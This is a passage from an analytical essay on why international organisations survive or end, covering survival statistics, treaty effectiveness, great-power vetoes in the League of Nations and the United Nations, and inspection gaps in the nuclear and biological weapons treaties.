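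The risk that an organisation will end is highest in its first thirty years, lower between thirty and fifty, and roughly level from about fifty. The early loss of fragile organisations could produce this pattern even if no organisation became safer with age. Suppose half of all new organisations have a 5 per cent chance of ending each year, and the other half a 1 per cent chance. The average risk starts at 3 per cent. After thirty years, nearly four fifths of the fragile organisations have ended, and the average risk among the survivors is about 1.9 per cent.

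The risk also depends on world events. The table gives Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's figures for the share of existing organisations that ended per decade and the share of organisations under ten years old that ended.

| Period | Main upheaval | All organisations | Under ten years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914–1923 | First World War and its aftermath | 35% | 35% |
| 1924–1928 | None | 0% | 0% |
| 1929–1938 | Great Depression | 22% | 26% |
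| 1939–1949 | Second World War and its aftermath | 27% | 55% |
| 1950–1955 | None | 19% | 11% |
| 1956–1967 | Decolonisation | 19% | 16% |
| 1968–1978 | None | 8% | 15% |
| 1979–1988 | None | 6% | 5% |
| 1989–1998 | End of the Cold War | 18% | 10% |
| 1999–2016 | None | 6% | – |

Between 18 and 35 per cent of organisations ended per decade in times of upheaval, compared with 0 to 19 per cent in calmer times. Organisations under ten years old were especially likely to end around the Second World War, with 55 per cent ending between 1939 and 1949. But young organisations ended at the same rate as the rest around the First World War, and at a lower rate after the Cold War. The evidence that upheaval is worst for new institutions therefore comes largely from 1939 to 1949, when only 19 organisations ended. Even so, the organisations that ended were on average younger than the survivors in every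 period.

Technical organisations survived both world wars at much higher rates than others. Around the First World War, 11 per cent of them ended, compared with 46 per cent of the rest. Around the Second World War, the figures were 16 and 38 per cent. Nineteen of the organisations that survived the 1940s had existed before 1914, and fourteen of those still operate. Most do narrow technical work, like the International Telecommunication Union, which dates from 1865, and none deals with security or trade.

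The International Red Locust Control Service did technical work, but a dispute unrelated to that work split its members. Newly independent African states left because of their growing conflict with South Africa and Portugal, and formed a separate group. The Service closed in 1970, during a calm period for the world as a whole.

### Whether staff or members protect an organisation

Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, studied a smaller sample in more detail. They drew 150 organisations from a list of 534, balanced the sample by region and field, and made sure it included prominent ones such as the United Nations and NATO. By 2014, 36 (24 per cent) had died in their strict sense, 16 had been replaced by a new organisation and 9 had become part of an existing one. Counting all three groups, 41 per cent had ended, close to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's 39 per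 cent.

Debre and Dijkstra conclude that the size of an organisation's secretariat is the only significant predictor of its death, although majority voting and breadth of purpose also matter in some of their models. An organisation with more than fifty permanent staff had about a ninth of a smaller one's risk of dying in their main model, which covers 1945 to 2014, and just under a quarter in the model that goes back to 1815. Only four large organisations in the sample died. Three, including the League of Nations, died after great upheavals. The fourth, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, faced a rapidly changing field and competition from UNESCO.

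Staff can protect an organisation by finding money when governments stop providing it. After the United States announced in 2018 that it would stop funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, the agency lobbied other governments to contribute more. During the Second World War, the International Bureau of Education issued postage stamps to pay for sending books to prisoners of war. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that independent income helped this bureau and the Bank for International Settlements survive, though her statistics do not measure it.

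The evidence on staff may exaggerate the benefit of a large staff, however. Debre and Dijkstra found exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the gaps were for organisations that had ended. Where numbers were missing, they classed an organisation as small unless the available descriptions suggested a sizeable staff, so some defunct organisations may look small only because they left few records. They also used staff numbers from the last year available, when a failing organisation might already have shrunk. This is less of a problem, because older yearbooks show that most organisations stayed on the same side of the fifty-person line throughout.

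The two studies disagree about whether having more members helps an institution survive. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's 2018 model, each additional member is associated with about a 3 per cent lower risk of death, while Debre and Dijkstra find no significant effect. The studies use different samples, controls and definitions of death, but the controls and definitions explain less of the disagreement than one might expect. Debre and Dijkstra find no significant effect of membership even in models that don't control for staff. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's estimated effect grows when she stops counting mergers and replacements as deaths, which brings her definition closer to theirs.

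A likelier reason is that the two studies counted members at different times. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted an organisation's members when it ended, or in 2015 if it still existed. A failing organisation may lose members before it ends, and a successful one has decades to attract them, so size may be a result of survival as much as a cause. Debre and Dijkstra avoided this problem by counting members every year, but only 36 organisations in their data ended, so they could easily have missed a real effect.

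In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's later figures, organisations that survived 1968–1978 had an average of 28 members at the start of the period, while those that ended had 8. For 1939–1949, the averages were 23 and 20. A large membership may therefore help in calm times but give little protection in a world war.

### No measure of violations

The researchers in both studies recorded such things as an organisation's age, members, field and rules, but not whether a member broke those rules, when the others found out or how they responded. Their results therefore show which organisations are fragile, but not how violations affect them. For instance, we cannot infer from the death rate in the 1940s that a new treaty has a 55 per cent chance of ending after a breach.

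The closest substitute is Debre and Dijkstra's variable for war between members, which did not significantly affect an organization's risk of death. But two states can fight each other without breaking the rules of an organization they both belong to, such as a fisheries commission.

No published study appears to test statistically whether violations shorten an international organisation's life. Among newer work, *Are international organisations in decline?* (Debre 2022) examines whether existing organisations are losing strength. Other studies have tested whether withdrawals lead to an organisation's death, but withdrawal is lawful, so they do not test the effect of violations.

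Such a study would be difficult. Researchers would need to know when each violation began and when other members discovered it. They would also find the most violations where verification was best, so an organisation with good inspectors could seem to have worse members than one where cheating went unnoticed. And organisations with undemanding rules would have few violations to count.

### Organisations that exist only on paper

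Both studies count an organisation as alive unless it has been inactive for about ten years, so one that meets only once a decade can still count as surviving. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, applied a stricter test to 70 organisations that promote free trade. For each year from 1948 to 2013, she checked whether an organisation had met and how much its members traded with one another. She compared that trade with the predictions of a gravity model, which estimates how much two countries should trade from the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a shared language.

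Gray classified each organisation every year. An organisation counted as alive if it met at least once that year and its members traded at least as much as predicted. It was a paper institution if it was active but its members traded less than predicted, and dead if it was inactive. About 52 per cent were alive, 38 per cent were paper institutions and 10 per cent were dead. These shares describe yearly classifications more than a fixed list of organisations.

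Some organisations moved between the categories. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade organisation, stopped meeting in 1994 when Libya refused to take its turn as president. It next met in full in 2012, after the Arab Spring. Gray classed it as a paper institution in 1994 and as alive again in 2013. It might have counted as dead in between under the usual ten-year rule.

Gray found that organisations were more likely to be alive if their secretariats had real authority and an attractive location. She measured attractiveness by the extra pay that the US State Department gives staff in difficult cities. This is only an indirect measure of the quality of an organisation's staff, and poverty or crime in the host city could also reduce trade directly. She also found that armed disputes between members made paper status more likely in two of her three main models, but did not make death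 more likely. This hints that serious conflict may leave an institution in place but ineffective, though the disputes were not necessarily violations of the trade agreements.

Low trade is also an imperfect sign that an organisation achieves nothing. The Economic Community of West African States, founded in 1975, did little to liberalise trade, but it began peacekeeping in 1990, and many observers now consider its peacekeeping arrangements the most effective in Africa. In a later policy brief, Gray instead compares an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record. This avoids estimating how much its members ought to trade, but an organisation can become busier without changing what governments do.

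Inferring commitment from an agreement's long life is also risky, because governments may choose a short term for an agreement they take seriously. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, criticises a study by Julian Nyarko for making this inference. Nyarko used survival analysis to argue that formal US treaties signal a stronger commitment than executive agreements, which a president concludes without the Senate's consent, because the treaties last longer.

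### Whether treaties change behaviour

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviews 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects, selected from 24,096 records in eleven databases, according to the lead researcher's account on Democracy Without Borders. It combines the results of the 82 better studies in a meta-analysis.

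Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties in other fields mostly did not, and some may have done harm. For example, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child probably increased child labour, according to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*.

Hoffman and colleagues also found that, of the features drafters can choose, only enforcement mechanisms showed potential to improve treaties outside trade and finance. Poirier and Hoffman present this finding to policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. The review also found that effective treaties worked more through norms that governments came to accept than through slow legal change.

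These results are the best general evidence available on treaties' effects, but the treaties that researchers have evaluated are not a random sample of the more than 250,000 that exist. An average can also hide successes. *Lessons for COP30*, an article on Earth.Org, notes that the Montreal Protocol phased out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, though industrial countries would probably have made many of those cuts anyway.

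It is also hard to separate a treaty's effects from the reasons states joined it. If well-behaved states are the most likely to join, a treaty will look effective even if it changes nothing. If governments join because a problem is getting worse, or if the treaty improves their reporting of abuses, the treaty may look harmful when it is not. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) points out that a treaty can attract well-behaved states and still restrain them, so evidence that such states were more likely to join does not prove that the treaty has no effect.

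The same problem affects the finding on enforcement. States may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. If so, the penalties would appear to cause compliance that would have happened without them.

Gray's finding that many trade organisations exist only on paper is compatible with the success of trade treaties. Suppose a gravity model predicts trade of 100 between a group of countries that would trade 60 without an agreement and trade 80 with it. A study of the treaty's effect would find that it increased trade by a third. Gray would still class the organisation as a paper institution, because its members trade less than predicted.

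The longest-lived organisations also do not necessarily have the most effect. Trade treaties have the best record of changing behaviour, but trade organisations end more often than technical ones. A body that standardises units of measurement may last because nobody has much reason to break its rules.

### What the four explanations gain and lose

Deaths of international organisations cluster in periods when power shifts between states, which supports explanations based on power. But wars and depressions also change what members need from an organisation, so the timing does not prove that strong states ended the ones they disliked. Debre and Dijkstra tested two more direct measures, the distribution of power among members and war between them, and neither predicted whether an organisation would die. A realist could reply that organisations with many staff may last because powerful states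 pay for large secretariats. Debre and Dijkstra accept that staff numbers can reflect how much members have invested.

The evidence supports enforcement as a way to change behaviour, but not as a way to keep an organisation alive. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni scored each organisation on whether it had central arrangements for settling disputes, monitoring members and enforcing rules. These arrangements did not make organisations significantly less likely to end in the periods she examined. In 1939–1949, the organisations that ended scored slightly higher than the survivors, at 0.6 compared with 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3. Scores this low mean that few organisations had much enforcement, so the data are a weak test of whether strong enforcement would help them survive.

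Explanations based on flexibility have the least support in the data. Debre and Dijkstra expected organisations to last longer if their treaties allowed withdrawal or amendment, or defined their mandates loosely, but none of these features made a significant difference. Majority voting did, but its effect depended on the organisation's age. Organisations that used it were more likely to die in their first years than those that decided by consensus, but less likely to after about a decade.

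The design school can fairly object that this did not test its main claim, which concerns what a state must give up to use an escape clause. Debre and Dijkstra recorded whether a treaty had certain provisions, not what states gave up to use them. There was also little variation to study, because only about a quarter of the treaties lacked explicit rules on amendment or withdrawal. The models did not include the managerial school's preferred remedies, such as financial help.

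The data give the most support to explanations based on habit, staff and norms. Organisations with large secretariats tend to last longer, technical bodies whose standards many others depend on are unusually durable, and Hoffman and colleagues find that successful treaties work largely through norms. However, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni thinks that theories of path dependence overstate how hard institutions are to replace. Governments replaced 61 organisations with successors, more than they ended in any other way. The difficulty of starting again does seem to deter them when an organisation has more elaborate institutions, such as procedures for arbitration. In Debre and Dijkstra's main model, the risk of replacement for such organisations was less than a fifth of that for simpler ones.

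## Vetoes in the League of Nations and the United Nations

A veto lets one member block a decision alone. Under a unanimity rule every member has one, while in the United Nations Security Council only five do. Debre and Dijkstra's finding that majority voting is riskier in an organisation's first years fits an old argument that strong states need a veto because they will not stay in a body that can outvote them on matters of war. A veto also prevents the other members from committing the organisation to a war it might well lose against a great power.

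Critics reply that a veto protects the violators who can do the most damage. A permanent member of the Security Council can invade a neighbour and then block every binding response. A commentator quoted in the Catalan newspaper Ara describes Russia as a guarantor of international law that violated the treaty it is supposed to uphold when it invaded Ukraine. On this view, the veto keeps the strongest states in the UN but takes away much of the UN's influence over their behaviour.

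The argument rests mainly on two organisations. The League of Nations, founded in 1920, lost four great powers and dissolved after 26 years. The UN has lasted three times as long and has kept all of its great powers.

### The League's unanimity rule

The League had an Assembly of all its members and a smaller Council, on which the great powers held permanent seats. Article 5 of its founding treaty, the Covenant, required the agreement of every member at the meeting for most decisions, according to the text published by UN Geneva. Procedural matters, including appointing a committee of inquiry, needed only a majority.

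A great power could block many of the League's decisions but not always its own condemnation, because the unanimity rule had exceptions for violators. Under Article 15, the votes of the parties to a dispute did not count when the Council or Assembly reported on it. Under Article 16, a member that went to war in breach of the Covenant was to face an immediate trade boycott by all the other members, who could also expel it without its consent.

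In 1921 the League Assembly resolved that each government should decide for itself whether another member had broken the Covenant. Sanctions did not require a unanimous vote, but nobody could compel a government to impose them.

### Manchuria, 1931–1933

On 18 September 1931, Japanese officers set off an explosion on a Japanese-owned railway in Manchuria, blamed Chinese soldiers, and used the explosion as a pretext to occupy the region. China appealed under Article 11, which allowed the League to take "any action that may be deemed wise" when war threatened. Members understood this article to require a unanimous vote that included the parties to the dispute. On 24 October the Council voted 13 to 1 for Japan to withdraw its troops by mid-November, but the resolution failed because Japan voted against it.

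In December the Council agreed unanimously, at Japan's suggestion, to send a commission of inquiry under Britain's Earl of Lytton. By the time it reached Manchuria the following April, Japan had set up a puppet state there, Manchukuo. The Lytton report, published in October 1932, rejected Japan's claim of self-defence and found that Manchukuo did not come from a genuine independence movement. It recommended self-government for Manchuria under Chinese sovereignty, with protection for Japan's economic interests.

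China had meanwhile invoked Article 15 and taken the case to the Assembly, where Japan's vote did not count. On 24 February 1933 the Assembly endorsed the commission's main findings by 42 votes to 1, with Siam abstaining. The Japanese delegates walked out, and a month later Japan gave notice that it was leaving the League.

Japan stayed in the League while it could block decisions and left soon after it lost that power, as defenders of the veto would expect. But the veto does not explain why Japan escaped sanctions, because the other members still imposed none after February 1933, when Japan could no longer stop them. Since neither side had declared war, governments could avoid finding that Japan had "resorted to war" in the sense of Article 16. They were also in the middle of a depression, and the United States, Japan's largest trading partner, did not belong to the League.

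### Ethiopia, 1935–1936

Italy invaded Ethiopia, another League member, on 3 October 1935. Within four days the rest of the Council had found Italy in breach of the Covenant, and 50 of the 54 states in the Assembly agreed. From 18 November most members banned arms sales and loans to Italy, stopped buying Italian goods, and stopped selling Italy materials such as rubber, tin and nickel. League of Nations (1936), a handbook that the League's information section published during the war, said the League had "not failed in its duty".

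The sanctions left out oil, which Italy had to import and its army could not advance without. One reason was that the United States produced more than half the world's oil and might replace whatever League members stopped selling. In February 1936 a League committee estimated that an oil embargo would take effect in about three and a half months if every supplier joined it. The embargo would achieve little unless the United States at least limited its sales to their normal level.

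The other reason was fear of war. Mussolini signalled that he would treat an oil embargo as a hostile act. Britain did not want to fight Italy in the Mediterranean, and France wanted Italian help against Germany. In December 1935 the British and French foreign ministers, Samuel Hoare and Pierre Laval, secretly agreed to offer Italy large parts of Ethiopia. The plan leaked, and public anger forced Hoare to resign, but discussion of an oil embargo had stalled. Britain also left the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships.

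Italian forces, which had used mustard gas, captured Addis Ababa in May 1936. The League Assembly voted in July to abandon the sanctions, and governments lifted them on the 15th.

Italy had no veto over the League's response. The League identified the violator quickly and almost unanimously, but its members chose penalties too weak to stop the war in Ethiopia. Punishment by many parties usually faces this difficulty. Britain and France would have borne most of the military risk of stronger penalties, and they also had the most to lose if Italy sided with Germany.

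### How the League lost its members

Germany announced its exit from the League in October 1933, after failing at a disarmament conference to win equal rights to arm itself. Italy gave notice in December 1937. Several smaller states also left in these years, some to save money and some because they no longer expected the League to protect them.

The Soviet Union joined the League in 1934 and was the only member it expelled. The Soviet Union invaded Finland on 30 November 1939, and the Council expelled it two weeks later. Only seven Council members voted in favour, while the rest abstained or stayed away. The expulsion did not stop the war, which Finland lost the following March. But it helped ensure that the League would not continue, because after 1945 the Soviet Union would not return to a body that had expelled it.

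The League's membership peaked at 58. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) reports that only 23 countries remained when the League ended in April 1946. That appears to be the number of founding members that never left. The total was probably higher, since 34 states sent delegates to the final Assembly. The League continued to exist legally for about a decade after it lost its influence on questions of war.

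### Why five states have a veto

The great powers began to draft the UN Charter in 1944 at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington. They agreed that each should have a veto, but disagreed about whether a state could use its veto in a dispute to which it was a party. The Soviet Union insisted that it could. When the leaders met at Yalta in February 1945, Stalin reminded Churchill and Roosevelt that the League had expelled the Soviet Union in 1939.

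They reached a compromise, which is now Article 27(3). A permanent member that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Security Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but may veto sanctions or the use of force. Members observed the duty to abstain eight times between 1946 and 1951 and have mostly ignored it since, according to *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work.

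Smaller states objected to the veto at the San Francisco conference that spring. An Australian amendment would have removed it from all decisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes, but lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. Tom Connally, an American senator, told the delegates that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but also that they had torn up the Charter, and he then tore up his own copy.

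In a research note on how the UN Charter came about, Van der Merwe and Hadshar consider some form of veto close to inevitable. The US Congress demanded one, and the Soviet Union would not have accepted less power than the United States. Governments also expected the UN to command large armed forces, and no great power wanted others to send those forces into battle against its wishes. France's seat on the Security Council was less certain. Churchill wanted a second European power on the Council, and France had to be persuaded to accept.

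Their claim that Congress kept the United States out of the League for lack of a veto is doubtful. The United States would have had a permanent seat on the League's Council and, under the unanimity rule, could have blocked most of its decisions. The senators who opposed the League objected mainly to Article 10, under which members promised to protect one another against aggression. In 1945 the Senate approved the UN Charter by 89 votes to 2, but by then the war had changed many Americans' minds about staying out of world politics.

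The veto also protects the five permanent members from expulsion. The General Assembly can suspend or expel a state only on the Security Council's recommendation, which any permanent member can veto. Two thirds of the members, including all five, would have to ratify an amendment to change this rule. The nearest thing to an exception came in 1971, when the Assembly gave China's seat to the People's Republic and removed the representatives of the government in Taiwan. The Assembly treated this as a decision about who represented China, so no veto applied. Some Ukrainian officials have argued that Russia never properly inherited the Soviet seat, but other governments have accepted Russia in it since 1991.

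### Korea and Suez

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950. The Soviet Union was boycotting the Security Council because Taiwan held China's seat, so it wasn't there to veto a response. Within two weeks the Council recommended that members help South Korea and asked the United States to command their forces.

The Soviet delegate returned in August and blocked further action. In November the General Assembly passed the Uniting for Peace resolution, which lets the Assembly meet within 24 hours and recommend measures, including force, when disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting. Any nine members of the Council can refer a matter to the Assembly, and no veto applies. Unlike the Council's decisions, the Assembly's recommendations are not binding. The Assembly has used the procedure to recommend military assistance only once, in February 1951, after China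 had entered the Korean War.

The Korean War is the best evidence of what the UN might do without a great-power veto. UN forces saved South Korea, but after they advanced into the North, China intervened, and the war continued until 1953 and ended close to where it had begun. Supporters of the veto can reasonably cite Korea as the kind of war the veto is meant to prevent. But the Soviet Union did not leave the UN over the war, even after the majority had found a way around its veto.

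In 1956 the violators were two permanent members, Britain and France. They attacked Egypt, together with Israel, to regain control of the Suez Canal, and vetoed Security Council calls for a ceasefire. The Council referred the matter to the General Assembly, which demanded a ceasefire and created a peacekeeping force. Britain and France withdrew within two months, mainly because the United States refused to support the falling pound until they did.

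### Iraq and Ukraine

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, no permanent member objected to expelling it, and the Council authorised force. In 2003 the United States and Britain wanted authority to invade Iraq because they believed it was hiding banned weapons. France said it would veto such a resolution. The two governments withdrew their draft and invaded in March, arguing that Iraq's breach of the 1991 ceasefire terms had revived the earlier authorisation. Most international lawyers rejected this argument, and Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, later called the war illegal under the Charter.

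The threat of a veto kept the Security Council from authorising the 2003 invasion of Iraq but did not stop the invasion. The Council also could not punish the United States and Britain, because each could veto any penalty. Even so, both returned to the Council within weeks, and in May it recognised their authority as occupying powers. They evidently still found its approval useful, but they got it without having to withdraw.

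Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and the next day vetoed a draft Security Council resolution that deplored the invasion. The Council then referred the war to the General Assembly, its first such referral in forty years. On 2 March, 141 states voted to demand that Russia withdraw, and five voted against. Later that year the Assembly recommended a register of the damage, and the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, set one up in 2023. Russia remains a permanent member of the Security Council and continues its war.

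In July 2022 the UN and Turkey negotiated an agreement that let Ukraine ship nearly 33 million tonnes of food across the Black Sea before Russia abandoned it a year later. Defenders of the veto can cite this as a benefit of keeping Russia in the UN, but the negotiations did not depend on the Security Council, so Russia could have made a similar agreement without a permanent seat.

### How often members use the veto

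The table, based on *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), counts vetoes in public meetings up to 7 April 2026.

| Permanent member | All vetoes | Against admitting new UN members | Since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union/Russia | 156 | 51 | 42 |
| United States | 94 | 7 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 22 | 2 | 19 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 0 |

These 320 vetoes blocked 265 proposals, since more than one member vetoed some of them. Russia cast two more vetoes and China cast one in September and October 2026. The Council had adopted 2,815 resolutions by the end of January 2026, according to Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *United Nations Security Council voting data* (2024). This comparison makes the veto look rarer than it is, because members often drop a draft when they know it will fail. On the other hand, Sievers and Daws (2025) point out in *Veto statistics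 adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace* that the early Soviet total includes repeated vetoes of the same applicants for membership.

Vetoes were rarest in the 1990s, when they blocked ten drafts. Security Council Report counts 47 vetoes between 2015 and 2024, compared with 36 in the previous 25 years. Russia has vetoed 18 drafts on Syria alone. The United States has used the veto most often to protect Israel, including twice in 2025, when it blocked calls for a ceasefire in Gaza. In September, it explained that the draft failed to condemn Hamas or recognise Israel's right to defend itself, according to Global Issues' *Security Council* (2025).

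The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against targets in more than ten countries, including its Gulf neighbours. On 11 March the UN Security Council condemned Iran's attacks on those neighbours. The United States could have vetoed any resolution condemning the original attack. In April Russia and China vetoed a draft on reopening the Strait of Hormuz, even though its sponsors had removed any authorisation of force to win their abstention, according to Business Standard's *Russia, China veto UN resolution on Hormuz ahead of Trump's deadline*.

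A single veto can also end work that the Council has already approved, if the mandate needs regular renewal. In March 2024 a Russian veto ended 14 years of expert monitoring of the sanctions on North Korea. In September 2026 Russia and China vetoed the renewal of a similar panel on Iran. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reports that the Iran sanctions committee also had no chair and could do no work. Britain insisted that the sanctions were still binding, but Russia and China maintain that they expired in October 2025. On 30 October 2026 Russia vetoed an American plan to close the peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara. Russia's own draft to extend the mission won only three votes, a day before the mandate was due to run out, according to Boston 25 News' *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*.

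Drafters can reverse the effect of a veto by making the penalty continue unless members agree to lift it. Sanctions without an end date work this way, since any permanent member can veto their removal. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran went further. If a participant complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, and one veto could defeat that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in August 2025. Russia and China could not block the sanctions' return, so they denied that it was legally valid and obstructed the committee and experts meant to monitor the sanctions.

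Since April 2022 the General Assembly has had to debate every veto within ten working days, unless it is already discussing the matter in an emergency session. Members had triggered this rule 15 times by early November 2026, according to allAfrica's *L'Assemblée générale se réunit mardi pour discuter du recours au veto*. The rule is meant to make vetoes more embarrassing, but there is little sign that it deters them. Based on Sievers and Daws's figures, vetoes blocked fewer than two draft resolutions a year from 2000 until the rule took effect, and about five a year from then until September 2025. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza probably account for much of that increase.

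### What the comparison can establish

Even if the veto has helped keep the great powers in the UN, it would not necessarily have kept them in the League. Germany left before the League had condemned it for anything. A veto would have spared Italy the sanctions it resented, but Italy stayed for 17 months after they ended and left once it had aligned itself with Germany. The veto would probably have mattered most to Japan, which left over a vote against it, and to the Soviet Union, which the League expelled.

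The League and the UN also differed in other ways that affect survival. The United States never joined the League, which left a large gap in any serious boycott, but it helped found the UN and has been its largest funder. The UN does far more than the League did, including peacekeeping and famine relief, which gives members more to lose by leaving. The only state to have left, Indonesia, returned in 1966 after less than two years. Since 1949, at least two great powers have had nuclear weapons, which discourage them from fighting each other regardless of the Security Council's rules.

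The war in Ukraine suggests that nuclear weapons can deter intervention even without a veto. Russia has no veto in NATO, yet NATO's members refused to send troops to fight Russia because they feared a nuclear war. The UN would probably have stayed out of the war even if Russia could not have vetoed intervention. The veto may have made more difference to sanctions. Western governments imposed their own, but the Security Council could have required every UN member to do so. But China could also have vetoed this, and states that wanted Russian oil might have ignored it, much as some League members ignored the boycott of Italy.

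The critics' case has a similar weakness. They can show that permanent members break the Charter without punishment from the Council, but the League also failed to stop violators that had no veto over its response. Removing the veto would help only where it blocks action that enough states are willing to take.

### Organisations that decide by majority

The Council of Europe can suspend or expel a member by a two-thirds vote. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the organisation's parliamentary assembly took away the Russian delegates' votes. Russia boycotted the assembly and in 2017 stopped paying its contributions. The assembly restored the delegates' rights in 2019, although Russia still held Crimea, and Russia resumed its payments. In March 2022, three weeks after the full-scale invasion, Russia gave notice to leave. The member governments expelled it the next day. The European Court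 of Human Rights, which belongs to the organisation, cannot hear cases about what Russia has done since September 2022.

The members could act in 2022 because Russia had no veto, and they did so when they no longer thought its membership worth preserving. Between 2014 and 2019 they had tried to punish Russia while keeping it as a member, and then dropped the punishment. During that time, Russians could still bring cases against their government before the court.

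States that lose majority votes do not always leave. Syria stayed in the Chemical Weapons Convention after other members voted to suspend its rights. But Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left the Economic Community of West African States in January 2025, after being suspended and sanctioned over military coups. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite one study that finds more withdrawals from organisations with greater authority, and another that finds no relationship between the two.

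Some organisations combine majority voting with a right to opt out. The International Whaling Commission can change its hunting rules by a three-quarters vote, but a member that objects in time is not bound by the change. In 1982 the commission voted to suspend commercial whaling. Norway objected and still hunts whales as a member. Japan also objected but withdrew its objection under American pressure, and it left in 2019 after failing to get the ban lifted. The right to opt out helped keep Norway in the commission, but it also exempted one of the states that the ban was mainly meant to restrain.

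Suppose a powerful state gains 10 a year from membership, and each year there is a one-in-ten chance that the other members will want to impose a measure that would make it lose 150. Under majority rule the state expects to lose 15 a year, so it stays out. With a veto it joins, but the others can never impose the measure. If the state would lose only 50 from the measure, its expected loss is 5 a year, and it will join even without a veto. Giving it one would then weaken the organisation for no benefit. Founders therefore need to know how much a powerful state values membership, but the state has an incentive to understate this during negotiations.

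### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be a record of violations across many organisations, showing for each violation whether the violator could block the response, what the other members did, and whether the violator stayed and changed its behaviour. Researchers would have to compare states of similar power, because strong states are more likely to have a veto and also more likely to escape punishment without one. Government archives could help show whether a state that threatened to leave meant it.

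Researchers could also study organisations that changed their voting rules while keeping most of their members. For example, governments gave up their veto over trade rulings when the WTO replaced GATT's procedure. If strong states stay only where they have a veto, some should have left, but none did. However, appointing appeal judges still required consensus, so the United States kept a veto over those appointments and used it to avoid rulings it disliked.

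## Inspection and punishment in the weapons treaties

States can respond to a violation only after they learn of it. Nearly every state belongs to both the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Governments have seriously violated both, but only the NPT has inspectors.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. A party that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, but it has no right to send inspectors. The United States could accept the lack of inspections because it had already given up biological weapons in 1969 and relied on nuclear weapons to deter attacks.

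The Soviet Union had helped to draft the convention, but it was expanding its weapons programme when the treaty took effect in 1975. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed vaccines and medicines. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy director, later estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people. He also said that a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax in one wartime production run.

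In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, during the first review of the Biological Weapons Convention, but it could not check the answer. Some American scientists, including the biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet account plausible. In 1992 Meselson led a team to the city. They mapped where the victims had been when the spores escaped and reported in *Science* in 1994 that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

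Defectors exposed the wider programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989 and described it. The British and American governments privately pressed Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 their experts visited four sites, where their hosts insisted that all the work was defensive. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and banned it, and Alibek left for the United States later that year. By then the violation had lasted seventeen years, since the treaty began, and for the first fourteen other governments had suspicions but no inside account.

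No party left the convention over this, and it remained in force, although it had failed to restrain the state with the largest programme. This is weak evidence that the treaty was resilient, because the other great powers did not want to return to biological weapons and so gave up little by complying, even while the Soviet Union cheated.

The lack of inspections may also have encouraged the violation. Soviet officials told their scientists that the United States had kept a secret programme. Alibek believed this until December 1991, when he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and saw no sign of one. Earlier visits might have removed that justification, though the leaders who ordered the Soviet programme may have had other reasons.

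### Attempts to add inspections

Negotiations on a legally binding protocol to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention began in the 1990s and halted in 2001, as CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) recounts. The draft would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and admit visitors, and would have created an organisation to investigate suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that the inspections would not catch a determined cheat but would expose defence research and drug companies' secrets.

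Iraq had recently provided some support for the first half of that argument. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors had wider powers there than any treaty would have given them, yet Iraq hid its biological weapons programme from them for four years. It admitted to having a programme in July 1995, after inspectors found that it had imported nearly 40 tonnes of material for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. A fermenter that makes vaccine can also make anthrax, and laboratory staff can quickly destroy the evidence. But the inspectors eventually found the discrepancy, while nobody had been able to look for one in the Soviet Union.

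The parties returned to the subject in 2022, when they set up a working group. Its draft report would create one body to advise on new science and another to help countries use biology peacefully. On verification, the draft mostly lists what further talks might cover. By late August 2026 negotiators had provisionally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). However, none of it binds anyone unless the group agrees on the whole text by consensus, and Iran and Russia have raised objections. The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the process risked "imploding". Some delegates have begun to wonder whether a different forum might work better, and CBW Events suggests the Geneva Protocol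 of 1925.

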